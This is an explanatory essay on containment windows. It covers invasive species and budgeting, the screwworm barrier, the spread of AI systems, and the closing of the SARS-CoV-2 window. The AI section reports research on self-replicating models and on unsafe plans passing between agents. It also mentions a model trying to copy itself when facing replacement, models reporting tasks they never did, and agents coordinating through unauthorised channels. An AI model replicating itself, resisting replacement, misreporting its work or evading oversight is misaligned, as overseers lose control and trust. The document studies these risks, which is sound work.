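An agency could not decide how to spend its budget from the ratios on the curve, even if they were exact. In *Budgeting and portfolio allocation for biosecurity measures* (2019), Kompas, Chu and colleagues object to the usual practice of ranking projects by average return and funding the top one in full, because the average depends heavily on how much an agency already spends. The next dollar should instead be judged by the extra damage it would prevent.

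Suppose an agency can put money into border inspection or into containing a weed, and that each successive million avoids the following damage (the figures are invented):

| | Border inspection | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $180 million | $8 million |
| Second $1 million | $20 million | $6 million |
| Third $1 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| Fourth $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |

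After $2 million of spending on each, inspection has an average return of 100 to 1 and containment 7 to 1. An agency with $4 million that followed the averages would spend it all on inspection and avoid $206 million of damage. Splitting the money equally would avoid $214 million, because once inspection has its first $2 million, the next million does more good in containment. With different numbers, the next dollar could do more good in inspection, and at an underfunded border it might avoid more than $100 of damage. The curve alone therefore can't show whether the 40 to 60% that Victoria spent on established species was too much.

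The benefit-cost ratio and the net benefit can also give different rankings when projects differ in size. A $1 million eradication that avoids $25 million of damage has a better ratio than a $20 million containment programme that avoids $200 million, but its net benefit is $24 million, compared with $180 million for containment. *Biosecurity Economics* finds that whether the two criteria conflict depends on the rate of spread, the degree of damage and the time until detection.

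Kompas and colleagues also work out when early detection makes removal cheaper. In their model, an incursion grows exponentially at a rate r, and they discount future costs at a rate ρ, roughly the interest rate the money could earn in the meantime. If detection takes τ years, the present value of the removal cost is proportional to e^((r − ρ)τ), so delay raises it whenever r is greater than ρ.

At a discount rate of 5%, delay makes removal more expensive for any pest that doubles in less than about 14 years. If a pest doubles every 2 years, finding it ten years later makes removal about 19 times as expensive. If it doubles every 20 years, the same delay makes removal 14% cheaper, although the damage the pest does in the meantime may still justify acting sooner.

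### Species that do not follow the curve

The curve traces a species that arrives, spreads and fills its range, but most arriving species do not spread this way. In the 1990s the British ecologist Mark Williamson proposed a "tens rule": about one in ten imported species escapes into the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. Later counts for mammals, birds and freshwater fish gave much higher rates, nearer one in two at each step. Still, as the insect ecologists Liebhold and Tobin put it, the damaging species are a conspicuous minority.

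The return on keeping a species out depends heavily on how likely it is to become a pest. Suppose a species would do $100 million of damage if it became a pest, and keeping it out costs $1 million. If the agency knows it will become a pest, the return is 100 to 1. If it is an ordinary species loose in the wild, with a 1% chance of becoming a pest, the expected return is 1 to 1. At the higher rates for vertebrates, it would be 25 to 1. High ratios for prevention therefore depend on good prediction, and the Victorian framework acknowledges that a species' invasiveness and impact are not apparent early on. The return on early eradication also depends on prediction, since some incursions would have died out anyway, as some small disease outbreaks do by chance.

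Other species stay rare for decades and then spread. The ecologist Ingo Kowarik traced woody plants introduced to Brandenburg, Germany, and found an average of 147 years between a species' first cultivation there and its spread into the wild. Some plants can't spread until the climate warms or a new pollinator or new kind of disturbed land appears. Others grow exponentially from the start, but the growth looks flat while their numbers are small. The two cases call for different responses but look alike to observers. A long lag gives managers a long containment window, but it also makes the species seem harmless.

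A few invaders collapse on their own. When ecologists revisited sites in New Zealand that Argentine ants had overrun, the ants had disappeared from about 40% of them, and the populations had lasted 14 years on average. Anyone running a control program at those sites would probably have credited it with the ants' disappearance.

The area occupied may also be the wrong thing to plot. Fleming, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Invasive species and their impacts on agri-ecosystems*, point out that the curve is based on the assumption that damage rises in proportion to numbers. A pest may do no noticeable harm below some density, or most of its harm at low density, and for many species nobody has measured the relationship. Livestock losses to Australian wild dogs, for example, have no simple relation to the number of dogs. Wild dogs also roam over areas larger than most of the assets people want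 to protect, so defending one farm at a time can leave everyone worse off. The Daily Cardinal's *UW challenges invasive species paradigm* (2013) reports that in Wisconsin the presence of a waterweed can lower the value of lakeside property even if it never grows thick there.

Fleming and colleagues propose that managers should sometimes reduce an established pest to a density at which it can be contained, instead of defending assets forever, though they regard the economics as unproven. Some managers have gone further and removed an established pest entirely. Bermuda eradicated the Mediterranean fruit fly after a 55-year programme, according to Welsh and colleagues, and the largest example is the screwworm.

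### The screwworm and the permanent line

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, deer, pets and occasionally people. In the first half of the twentieth century it was firmly established across the southern United States, well into the stage of the invasion curve where only asset protection remains. Ranchers inspected their animals and treated the wounds one by one.

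Edward Knipling and Raymond Bushland of the US Department of Agriculture developed a way to control the fly that relies on females usually mating only once. If a factory rears flies in huge numbers, sterilises them with radiation and releases them from aircraft, most wild females mate with a sterile male and lay eggs that never hatch. Each wild generation is smaller than the last, while the number of sterile flies stays the same, so the method becomes more effective as the population shrinks. Ordinary pest control becomes less effective, because the last few animals are the hardest to find.

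The method eliminated the fly from Curaçao in 1954 and from the southeastern United States by 1959. The US government declared the country free of self-sustaining populations in 1966, although flies kept crossing from Mexico until 1982. Governments then moved the barrier south through Mexico and Central America, because a shorter barrier is cheaper to hold. By 2006 it lay in eastern Panama, near the Colombian border, where aircraft released about 20 million sterile flies a week. The fly remained common in South America, so the releases had to continue indefinitely. In the curve's terms, the countries to the north had achieved eradication, but staying free of the fly depended on containment in Panama.

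This arrangement has stopped at least one reinvasion. In 2016 screwworms infested deer in the Florida Keys, and sterile flies from the Panama factory ended the outbreak within months.

The barrier failed in 2023, when Panama's recorded cases rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500. The fly reached Costa Rica the same year, then Nicaragua, Honduras and Guatemala, and southern Mexico in November 2024. Much of the spread was probably through the movement of infested cattle, some of them smuggled, since an animal on a lorry travels much farther than a fly. By September 2025 there was a case in Nuevo León, less than 70 miles from Texas. The United States had closed its border to live Mexican cattle, and in August 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced a factory in Texas meant to produce up to 300 million sterile flies a week.

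Part of the problem was that governments had given up the capacity to produce enough sterile flies. A factory in southern Mexico could once make about 500 million a week, but it closed in 2012, after the front had moved to Panama. The remaining factory could make about 100 million a week, which was ample for a narrow strip of Panama but not nearly enough for Mexico. The larger capacity had seemed wasteful during some 17 years of successful containment.

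The screwworm case therefore weakens the claim that a closed containment window stays closed, because this one reopened decades later, when somebody invented a tool that suited the fly's biology. It also supports the claim that containment takes sustained effort, since keeping the window open required permanent spending on a threat that most of the people protected had never seen.

### Pythons and abandoned machines

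Stone and Stone explicitly apply the invasive species comparison to AI. They start from the limits of ordinary liability law. A person hurt by a delivery robot can sue its owner if someone can trace the owner and the owner can pay. Nobody can sue whoever released the first Burmese pythons into the Everglades, and Stone and Stone expect some owners of AI-controlled machines to vanish in the same way.

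Their remedies adapt the rules for exotic animals. They consider licences for developers, for production (the counterpart of breeding) and for people who import or keep high-risk systems. Each machine would carry a tag, as a licensed animal might, and releasing one into the wild could be a crime. They also discuss kill switches, compensation for people harmed, and bounties for hunting down unclaimed machines.

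The python case supports the early part of this list better than the later part. A review that Stone and Stone cite finds it most plausible that the population grew from a small release before 1985, but scientists did not recognise it as established until 2000. Research they cite found that raccoon and opossum numbers fell by 99%. Florida now pays hunters and runs an annual competition, and Stone and Stone say that the state seems to be losing. Bounties bring in snakes, but a licence and a tag might have identified the owners while there were only a few snakes to find.

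But Stone and Stone mostly have in mind autonomous taxis, delivery robots and military hardware, which do not reproduce. If owners abandon 100 machines a year and none break down, there are 1,000 after ten years, and the number stops rising when people stop abandoning them. If 100 pythons double every two years, there are 3,200 after ten years, and banning the trade in pythons does not stop the ones already there from breeding. Abandoned machines have no doubling time, so they resemble litter more than an invasion, even though they could be dangerous and expensive.

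Stone and Stone raise the possibility of reproduction. They imagine AI-run factories that build altered versions of their own machines, and a footnote mentions a news report of a ChatGPT model that tried to copy itself to other servers when it believed it would be replaced. They don't estimate how fast either process could go, so their article doesn't show that AI systems would spread as pythons did. Still, their remarks about animals suggest that self-copying software could be harder to contain. They note that a single escaped python would probably never find a mate and would eventually die of old age, and neither limit applies to a program that can copy itself.

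## What it means for an AI system to spread

Rogue replication usually copies a model's weights (the file of numbers that determines its behaviour), while behavioural contagion spreads only an unsafe plan between agents. Models also spread through ordinary diffusion, when people download a published model or install a product that contains one, and nobody can recall those copies.

These three processes have different cases, routes and cures:

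| | Rogue replication | Behavioural contagion | Ordinary diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What multiplies | Running copies of a model | Agent sessions that follow an unsafe plan | Stored copies of the weights, and products that contain them |
| Route | Machines that the copies break into, rent or buy | Messages, shared files, writable websites | Downloads and installations by people |
| What counts as recovery | Someone shuts a copy down and keeps it from returning | The agent drops the plan, or its operator isolates or resets it | The holder deletes the copy |
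| Who could stop it | Owners of the machines, cloud companies, police | Whoever runs the agents and the channels between them | The developer before release, each holder separately afterwards |

### Copies outside the owner's control

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 and published a fuller account, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024. In METR's scenario, AI agents escape human control, acquire money and computing power, and use them to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier that would keep such a population small. PulseAugur's machine-written summary of the post, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, adds that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of rogue agents. Even so,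 METR gave low priority to setting a specific test threshold for this threat and focused on broader abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances.

METR's scenario was an argument about what could happen, and measurements were scarce. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied some in 2025 with a set of tests. UK AISI's *RepliBench* breaks replication into four abilities:

- obtaining the model's own weights
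- getting a copy running on a new machine
- obtaining the money or computing power to run more copies
- keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control.

A model needs all four, so a serious weakness in any one is enough to stop it. According to UK AISI, a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that passes them all might still fail to put the steps together.

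Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. This measure is generous, since a model can reach that 50% threshold by succeeding on only about 7% of its attempts. Whether 7% is enough depends on whether a copy can fail unnoticed and try again, because one that sets off an alarm the first time may not get another chance.

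The models were good at dealing with cloud companies and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. None passed the kind of identity check banks use, and they struggled to set up lasting copies. Some reported finishing tasks they had never started, or refused to continue after noticing the setting was simulated, so the scores may understate what they could do.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by the research group Palisade in May 2026, reports agents that broke into other computers and copied themselves there. The success rate of leading models in Palisade's tests rose from 6% to 81% in twelve months, according to Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*. Over the same period, that article adds, Anthropic removed self-replication from its highest safety triggers and OpenAI reclassified it as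 a research topic. The Palisade paper separates worms that people launch on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. The difference matters a great deal for prevention but less for containment, because responders have to find the same copies either way.

The most disputed results come from Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported on 12 October that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. They tested several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on a simulated network of eight machines. Only GLM-5.2, a fairly large Chinese model, completed the whole replication cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not all of them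 in sequence. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

The software executive Gregory Kurtzer replied that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed. He objected that the researchers had started the programs themselves, told them to spread and left the target machines without a password (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Zhou and Freeman concede the last point and describe their result as an upper bound on real-world success. Kurtzer's objections cast doubt on whether a model would do this unprompted or succeed against defended machines, but they cast less doubt on the finding that GLM-5.2 can complete the copying once it gets in.

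Another limitation seems more damaging to the comparison with disease, and The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also records it. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, so switching off that server would have ended the spread. A replicator that carried its own directing model could not be stopped this way, but nobody has shown one running on devices this cheap. Anthropic did get a smaller model to run across 15 television boxes, at a speed that works out to roughly a thousand words an hour.

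The key number for a containment window is R, which here means the new copies that one copy makes before someone removes it. R is the rate of copying multiplied by the time a copy survives. The published results are mainly about copying rather than survival, which depends on how hard people try to remove the copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, takes a step toward measuring survival with a test in which the model faces repeated threats of termination. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, calls the evidence on replication speculative and conflicting. It bases this judgment on two studies from 2025, one of them RepliBench, and newer tests have made part of it out of date. But its main criticism still holds, because no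 test has shown replication that continues without human help against realistic obstacles.

R could also change after a release. When small models in Anthropic's experiments left notes in a text file for later copies, their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A virus would need mutations to improve in this way. If each copy gets to try two new machines before someone removes it, and setting up is the only step that can fail, a 45% success rate gives an R of 0.9, and the spread dies out. An 84% success rate gives an R of about 1.7, and the spread grows.

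Rogue replication would probably have a containment window, whose length would depend mostly on where the copies can run. The largest models run only in data centres, where developers can more easily watch them and shut them down. Small models could run in many more places, and Zhou and Freeman think that a replicator built on them would double every few days. If it doubled every three days and responders could clean at most 10,000 devices, they would have about ten days after noticing it at 1,000 devices, or twenty after noticing it at 100. Anthropic's advice leaves out the containment window. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), the company recommended hardening systems against replicators, which is prevention on the invasion curve, and preparing for a world where they are "here to stay", which is asset protection.

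Some agents could replicate without copying any model weights. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, consists of a few text files that define its character and instructions, and it runs on a model hosted elsewhere. The essay *Personality self-replicators* points out that such an agent needs to copy only those files, which is far easier than stealing a leading model's weights. However, the agent depends on outside resources. If a company owns the model, it can cut the agent off, and the containment window stays open for as long as the company can recognise the agent's traffic. An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't have this weakness.

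### Plans that pass between agents

In the model that Tencent's Zhuque Lab published in September 2026, the counterpart of a patient is a session, meaning one run of an agent on one task. Wu and colleagues place each session in one of four states:

- S (susceptible): the session has not met the unsafe plan.
- E (exposed): it has received the plan but has neither acted on it nor passed it on.
- I (infected): it follows the plan and can pass it to others.
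- R (recovered): it has dropped the plan, or its operator has isolated or reset it.

R here names a state, and Wu and colleagues write the reproduction number as R0. One base model can be in several states at once, because it may be running thousands of sessions. Recovery gives no immunity, because a session that its operator has reset starts clean and can pick up the plan again.

When all the agents are alike, three quantities determine R0. An infected session passes the plan on at a rate λ (lambda), sessions recover or get isolated at a rate γ (gamma), and a session that receives the plan adopts it with probability q. An infected session lasts 1/γ on average, so it reaches λ/γ others, and a fraction q of them adopt the plan:

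R0 = (λ/γ) × q

Suppose an infected session passes its plan to λ = 2 others an hour, a fraction q = 0.4 of recipients adopt the plan, and γ is 0.5 an hour, so that a session stays infected for two hours on average. Then R0 = (2/0.5) × 0.4 = 1.6, and the plan can spread through the population. If the operator finds and isolates sessions twice as fast, γ is 1, R0 falls to 0.8, and each chain dies out. One original session leads on average to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − R0) = 5 sessions including the original. Halving λ or q would also reduce R0 to 0.8.

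The expected outbreak size rises steeply as R0 approaches 1, from 10 sessions at an R0 of 0.9 to 20 at 0.95. An operator whose system has an R0 just below 1 would see a few large clusters and might reasonably conclude that containment had failed.

With the same numbers, at an R0 of 1.6, each infected session produces new ones at a rate of 0.8 an hour and drops out at a rate of 0.5 an hour. Ignoring any delay between receiving a plan and adopting it, the number of infected sessions grows at a net rate of 0.3 an hour per session, which doubles it every 2.3 hours. One session would become a thousand in about a day. As with small disease outbreaks, many such chains would still die out by chance, about five in eight in this simple model.

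If an operator runs several models, each pair of sender and receiver has its own transmission rate, and R0 depends on all of these rates. One susceptible model that exchanges messages mainly with other sessions of itself can raise R0 for the whole population above 1, however resistant the other models are.

Wu and colleagues separate the spread of a plan from its origin, which they call accidental mutation. If an agent invents an unsafe plan once in 100,000 decisions on average, 100,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Making the agents ten times safer cuts this to about 10%, but having them make ten times as many decisions brings it back to 63%. Reducing the number of origins reduces harmful sessions proportionally when R0 is below 1, but mostly delays the spread when R0 is above 1.

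Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20 to test how readily agents adopt a plan. It contains 20 scenarios in areas such as finance, medical communication and incident response. In the main comparison, each of four models received a legitimate task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or work in which another model had already prepared the prohibited step. A separate log recorded whether the model carried out that step.

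The models caused harm in 0 to 5% of scenarios when the task was legitimate, and in 40 to 95% after exposure to the unsafe work. Every model caused less harm when asked directly than when it inherited the work, though for one the difference was only 90% against 95%. The rate was 40% for direct requests and 85% for inherited work in DeepSeek's V4 Flash, and 20% and 55% in GLM-5.3. A developer who tests only whether a model refuses harmful requests would therefore underestimate how easily it continues another agent's harmful work.

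The experiment gives only a rough estimate of q, because it counts completed harm and leaves out sessions that pass a plan along without acting on it. It does not estimate λ or γ. If 55% were the right q for GLM-5.3, R0 would exceed 1 once an infected session reached about two others. At 95%, slightly more than one would be enough. Nobody has measured whether real agents reach that many others.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and other gaps. They have no estimate of how often unsafe plans arise naturally, and a model that did no harm in 20 ordinary tasks could still do harm in up to 14% of such tasks. Each model ran each scenario once. A modified model wrote the unsafe work on demand, so that work may not resemble what agents really send each other. The tests also cover only one handover between agents, so they could not have shown a self-sustaining outbreak. An absence of harm also doesn't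 show that a model recovered. When DeepSeek's model received only part of the unsafe work, it did no harm in 60 runs, but it never completed the safe alternative. It ran out of time or left the task unfinished.

An AI system that plans to spread also needs a route. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that supposedly separate runs could sometimes reach each other. In one widely used set-up, the default settings let information pass between two such runs, while another set-up blocked it. The researchers studied this after reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through unauthorised message boards, including during an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.

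The window for containing contagion among one operator's agents may never close. There is no deadline while R0 is below 1, and an operator has more control over R0 than any health ministry has had over a virus, because it can cut the connections between its agents, revoke their permissions and end every session at once. Wu and colleagues recommend measures of this kind but did not test them. The operator must also know that the plan is spreading and control the channel it spreads through. A plan left on a public website can infect new sessions after the last infected one has ended, much as a pest can reinvade from a neighbouring country. If several companies' agents read the same site, no single company can stop the spread by resetting its own agents.

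### Weights that anyone can download

Published weights spread because people want them. Nolan reports that anyone can download the small open-weight models and that no company controls where they run. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, in which open models made up about a third of all usage in late 2025. The data don't show how many copies exist.

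Most of this growth comes from people downloading a model from a public site, so the number of new copies depends on demand rather than on how many copies already exist. This is not reproduction in the epidemiologist's sense, and a published model, like the abandoned robots in Stone and Stone's article, has no natural doubling time. It also has almost no recovery rate, because a file does not wear out.

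The containment window for published weights closes at release, or strictly when the first outsider who means to keep the file finishes downloading it. For a model that people are waiting for, the two moments are nearly the same. Until then, one organisation holds every copy and can decide alone what happens to them. Afterwards, removal would require every holder to delete the file and nobody to put it back online. Divers in Darwin could see black-striped mussels on a marina wall, but a copy on a private disk gives outsiders no visible sign that it exists. A single surviving copy is also enough to make any number of new ones. Taking the file off a public site still slows the spread, which is containment in the pest manager's sense, but eradication is no longer achievable.

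A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model can still withdraw it whenever it chooses. Doing so would disrupt customers who depend on the model, which creates some of the pressure not to act. Building a model into devices is closer to publishing it, unless the company keeps a way to disable the model remotely.

Releasing a model's weights can be irreversible without being harmful. Most people who download a model do ordinary work with it, and a developer who releases a weak one gives up the chance to contain something that posed little danger. But the developer has to judge the danger in advance, and a model with fixed weights may become more capable after release as people find better ways to use it. The small models that improved with notes from earlier copies are a modest example.

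Ordinary diffusion also makes rogue replication easier. In RepliBench, models did poorly at obtaining weights protected by realistic defences, but an open-weight model's weights have no such protection. Zhou and Freeman note that a self-copying program could download its weights again from a public site instead of carrying them along. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle in their tests, was already public when they tested it.

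## How the containment window for SARS-CoV-2 closed

Nobody has yet seen a containment window close for an AI system, but epidemiologists have reconstructed how it closed for SARS-CoV-2 almost week by week, partly from the virus's genomes. Governments lost the chance to stop the virus when it had infected only a handful of people, then when it was spreading in one city, and then as it arrived in other countries. By late March 2020, most European governments had few options left except lockdowns.

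### The first infections

To estimate when the first person caught the virus, Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021), in *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, compared 583 genomes from China and estimated that those viruses last shared an ancestor around 9 December 2019. The first human case must be older, because early branches of a virus's family tree can die out before anyone samples them. To estimate its date, they simulated epidemics that each began with one person and kept the runs that fitted the earliest known patients. If newspaper reports of a case dating from 17 November are right, the first person in Hubei province caught the virus around 4 November. If the earliest genuine case dates from 1 December, the estimate moves to 17 November. Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022), in *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, estimated 18 November,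 with a range from 23 October to 8 December.

Even if the earliest of these central dates is right, only about nine people had caught the virus by 1 December. Any health department could have isolated nine people, but it could not have found them, because the virus was still unknown and there was no test for it. In the simulations, hospital admissions did not rise until the middle or end of December.

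The virus could also have died out without any intervention. About 70% of the simulated epidemics did, usually after a single infection and within about a week. When Pekar's team halved the number of contacts per person to imitate a rural community, 94.5% died out. Superspreading seems to have helped the virus survive, since 84% of epidemics died out in simulated populations without unusually well-connected people. In Hartfield and Alizon's simpler model, superspreading makes extinction more likely. The models probably disagree because in Pekar's networks the people with the most contacts are also the most likely to catch the virus early. In early November the virus was still more likely to die out than to cause a pandemic, but that would have happened only by luck.

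By the start of 2020 about 1,000 people in Wuhan had caught the virus, and the response had hardly begun.

### Wuhan before the cordon

China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, after local reporting failures had caused some delay. It published the virus's genome on 12 January, which allowed laboratories to build tests. The average time from falling ill to laboratory confirmation fell from 12 days among early patients to 3 days by early February.

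Doctors were also missing most infections. Li, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, modelled the spread of confirmed and missed infections among 375 Chinese cities, using travel data that Tencent had gathered from phones in the 2018 holiday season. The model best matched the order in which cases appeared across the cities if doctors had confirmed only 14% of infections between 10 and 23 January. People whom doctors missed were about half as contagious as confirmed patients, but so numerous that they caused most new infections. When Li and colleagues reran the model with these people infecting nobody, reported cases fell by 79%.

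This ruled out the approach that had worked against SARS. Li and colleagues estimated R at 2.38 in those two weeks. On their figures, R would still have been about 1.8 if no confirmed patient had infected anyone, so isolating every known case perfectly would have slowed the outbreak without stopping it. Besides symptomless infections, though, "undocumented" includes people with mild illness who never saw a doctor, and wider testing can find them. After 23 January the documented share rose to about 65%.

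At 10:00 on 23 January 2020, the authorities stopped all transport in and out of Wuhan, and a day later they extended the ban to all of Hubei. According to Science in the Classroom's *Wuhan lockdown*, this was apparently the largest cordon ever attempted. The Wuhan ban came two days before the Lunar New Year, and about 5 million people had probably already left the city.

Researchers at the University of Southampton and elsewhere modelled the epidemic across 340 Chinese cities, using phone-location data from the search company Baidu. In their model, the virus would have reached much more of the remote north and west without limits on travel between cities. But Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, an appraisal of that work, concludes that the limits came too late to change the total number of cases much, and that finding and isolating patients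 quickly did more.

The cordon therefore failed to hold the virus in Wuhan, but together with the other measures it ended sustained local transmission in China, which few outsiders had expected. Li and colleagues estimated that R fell to 1.34 by 3 February, and to 0.98 for the longer period up to 8 February. The range around the second figure was 0.83 to 1.16, so they could not tell whether the epidemic was shrinking. It was in fact shrinking, and China relaxed its restrictions in March and April. Li and colleagues had warned that other countries would need similar controls to keep the virus from coming back.

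### Hidden spread in February

The United States confirmed its first case on 21 January and France on 24 January. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. At that point governments outside China still had the option of catching each infected traveller on arrival and tracing that person's contacts, which was no longer possible in Wuhan.

Most countries tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been to China. This rule excluded anyone infected locally, so it could not reveal local spread. It also excluded travellers infected in Italy or Iran. Every case officials found therefore had a link to China, which seemed to confirm the rule.

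Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, estimated when local transmission began in different places and how much of it went undetected. Their model combines an epidemic simulation with data on air travel and commuting. It counts local transmission as under way once a place has ten new infections a day, a level at which an outbreak very rarely dies out by chance. California probably reached that level in the week of 19 January 2020, the same week that Wuhan went into lockdown. Italy, Britain, Germany and France followed around the end of January, and New York in early February. By 8 March, health authorities had detected about 9 in 1,000 infections in the United States and 35 in 1,000 in Europe.

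*Tracking the onset date of the community spread of SARS-CoV-2 in western countries* compares the estimated dates when community spread began with the dates of official action. The third column below assumes that one infected person started each outbreak.

| Place | First reported case | Estimated start of local spread | First limits on movement inside the country | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
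| Italy | 30 January | 13 January | 23 February | 41 |
| France | 24 January | 15 January | 12 March | 57 |
| Spain | 31 January | 23 January | 11 March | 48 |
| United Kingdom | 30 January | 28 January | 16 March | 48 |
| Germany | 27 January | 1 February | 13 March | 41 |
| New York | 1 March | 1 February | 22 March | 50 |

The starting dates are uncertain. *Tracking the onset date of the community spread of SARS-CoV-2* puts the start in Britain at 12 February if 100 people rather than one brought the virus there, and genetic evidence from Britain points to late February. In New York the genetic estimate is 20 February. *Molecular evidence of SARS-CoV-2 in New York before the first pandemic wave* reports viral traces in patient samples from late January, but without complete genomes nobody can tell whether those infections led to the wave in March. Still, an outbreak that doubles every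 3 days grows 128-fold in even three weeks of undetected spread.

Iran announced its first two confirmed cases on 19 February 2020, and both patients had died. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated that about 1 infection in 100 was fatal in England at the start of its epidemic. At that rate, two deaths imply about 200 infections a few weeks earlier, and probably more in Iran because its population is younger. By the time deaths reveal an outbreak, it is usually too large for contact tracing to contain.

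With a month of warning, governments could in principle have expanded laboratories and dropped the travel rule in February, when a few hundred tests a day might have found local clusters in London, Milan or New York. Davis and colleagues think wider testing would have given more chances to intervene early. They also find that travel bans failed because the main source of imported infections kept changing. Imports from China mattered in January, but later most of the infections arriving in Italy came from elsewhere in Europe, and most of those arriving in California came from other American states.

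### Britain in March

The British case is the best documented because a public inquiry has questioned the decision-makers. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, ministers did not see how far the virus had spread because testing was scarce and surveillance poor. Reassurances from the health department and a common belief that the country was well prepared made this worse. By 13 March, officials knew there were several times more cases than they had thought.

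The BBC's Pym reports that, according to the Inquiry, containment had failed by 12 March at the latest, but the government's scientific advisers had not recommended abandoning it. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry called this the wrong approach. By continuing with containment after it had failed, officials delayed other measures that could still have worked.

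On 12 March the government asked people with a cough or fever to stay at home. On 16 March it advised everyone to keep their distance from others and households to quarantine if one member fell ill. The mandatory lockdown followed on 23 March. Knock and colleagues estimate that R in England fell from 2.8 before these measures to 0.68 in mid-April, a drop of about 76%. A 64% drop would have brought it to 1.

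In November 2025 Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that all four UK governments had done "too little, too late". The Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) adds that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if they had introduced the advisory restrictions sooner. On this view, the last option Britain lost was a less disruptive way of getting R below 1.

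### How much a week was worth

Researchers at the University of Southampton modeled how China's epidemic would have changed if the same measures had started on different dates. In the model, starting one week earlier would have led to 66% fewer cases by the end of February, two weeks earlier to 86% fewer, and three weeks earlier to 95% fewer. Delays of one, two and three weeks would have multiplied cases by 3, 7 and 18.

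The model's percentages follow almost entirely from the doubling time. If cases double every 4.5 days until the measures begin, and the measures then work equally well whatever the date, starting one, two or three weeks earlier cuts cases by 66%, 88% and 96%. For England, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* gives reductions of 74% and 93% for starting one and two weeks earlier, which match the same calculation with a doubling time of 3.6 days. The paper also estimates that starting a week earlier would have cut deaths by about 34,000 and shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

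The assumption that measures work equally well on any date is weak. People in early March had seen fewer deaths on the news and might have obeyed less. An earlier lockdown might also have ended earlier, with more people still able to catch the virus. Knock and colleagues acknowledge that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also moved the autumn measures forward.

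Their own estimate is the one the Inquiry used. They fitted a model of infections in homes, hospitals and care homes to data on deaths, hospital admissions, test results and blood surveys in England's seven health regions. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced deaths up to 1 July 2020 from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down a week later raised them to 132,800. Based on the first result, the Inquiry wrote in its executive summary that modelling "has established" that about 23,000 fewer people would have died.

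Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected on behalf of the Office for Statistics Regulation, the statistics watchdog, that "established" overstated the certainty of the 23,000 figure. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who gave the evidence, had also told him that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the figure was not an estimate of the effect of an earlier lockdown alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that the wording was too definite. He kept the finding that a lockdown a week earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

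It is disputed whether the voluntary measures were enough to turn the epidemic round. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, estimated when people who died had been infected, using the dates of deaths, the usual time between infection and death, and as few other assumptions as he could. His reconstruction suggests that fatal infections were already falling before the full lockdown. If he is right, the milder measures and people's own caution may have been enough to bring R below 1, and the compulsory part of the lockdown gets too much credit. Delay would still have mattered, because if the measures of 16 March turned the epidemic, starting them on 9 March would have turned it at a smaller size. Wood and the Inquiry disagree much more about which measures Britain needed than about whether it needed them sooner.

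### Countries that suppressed the virus

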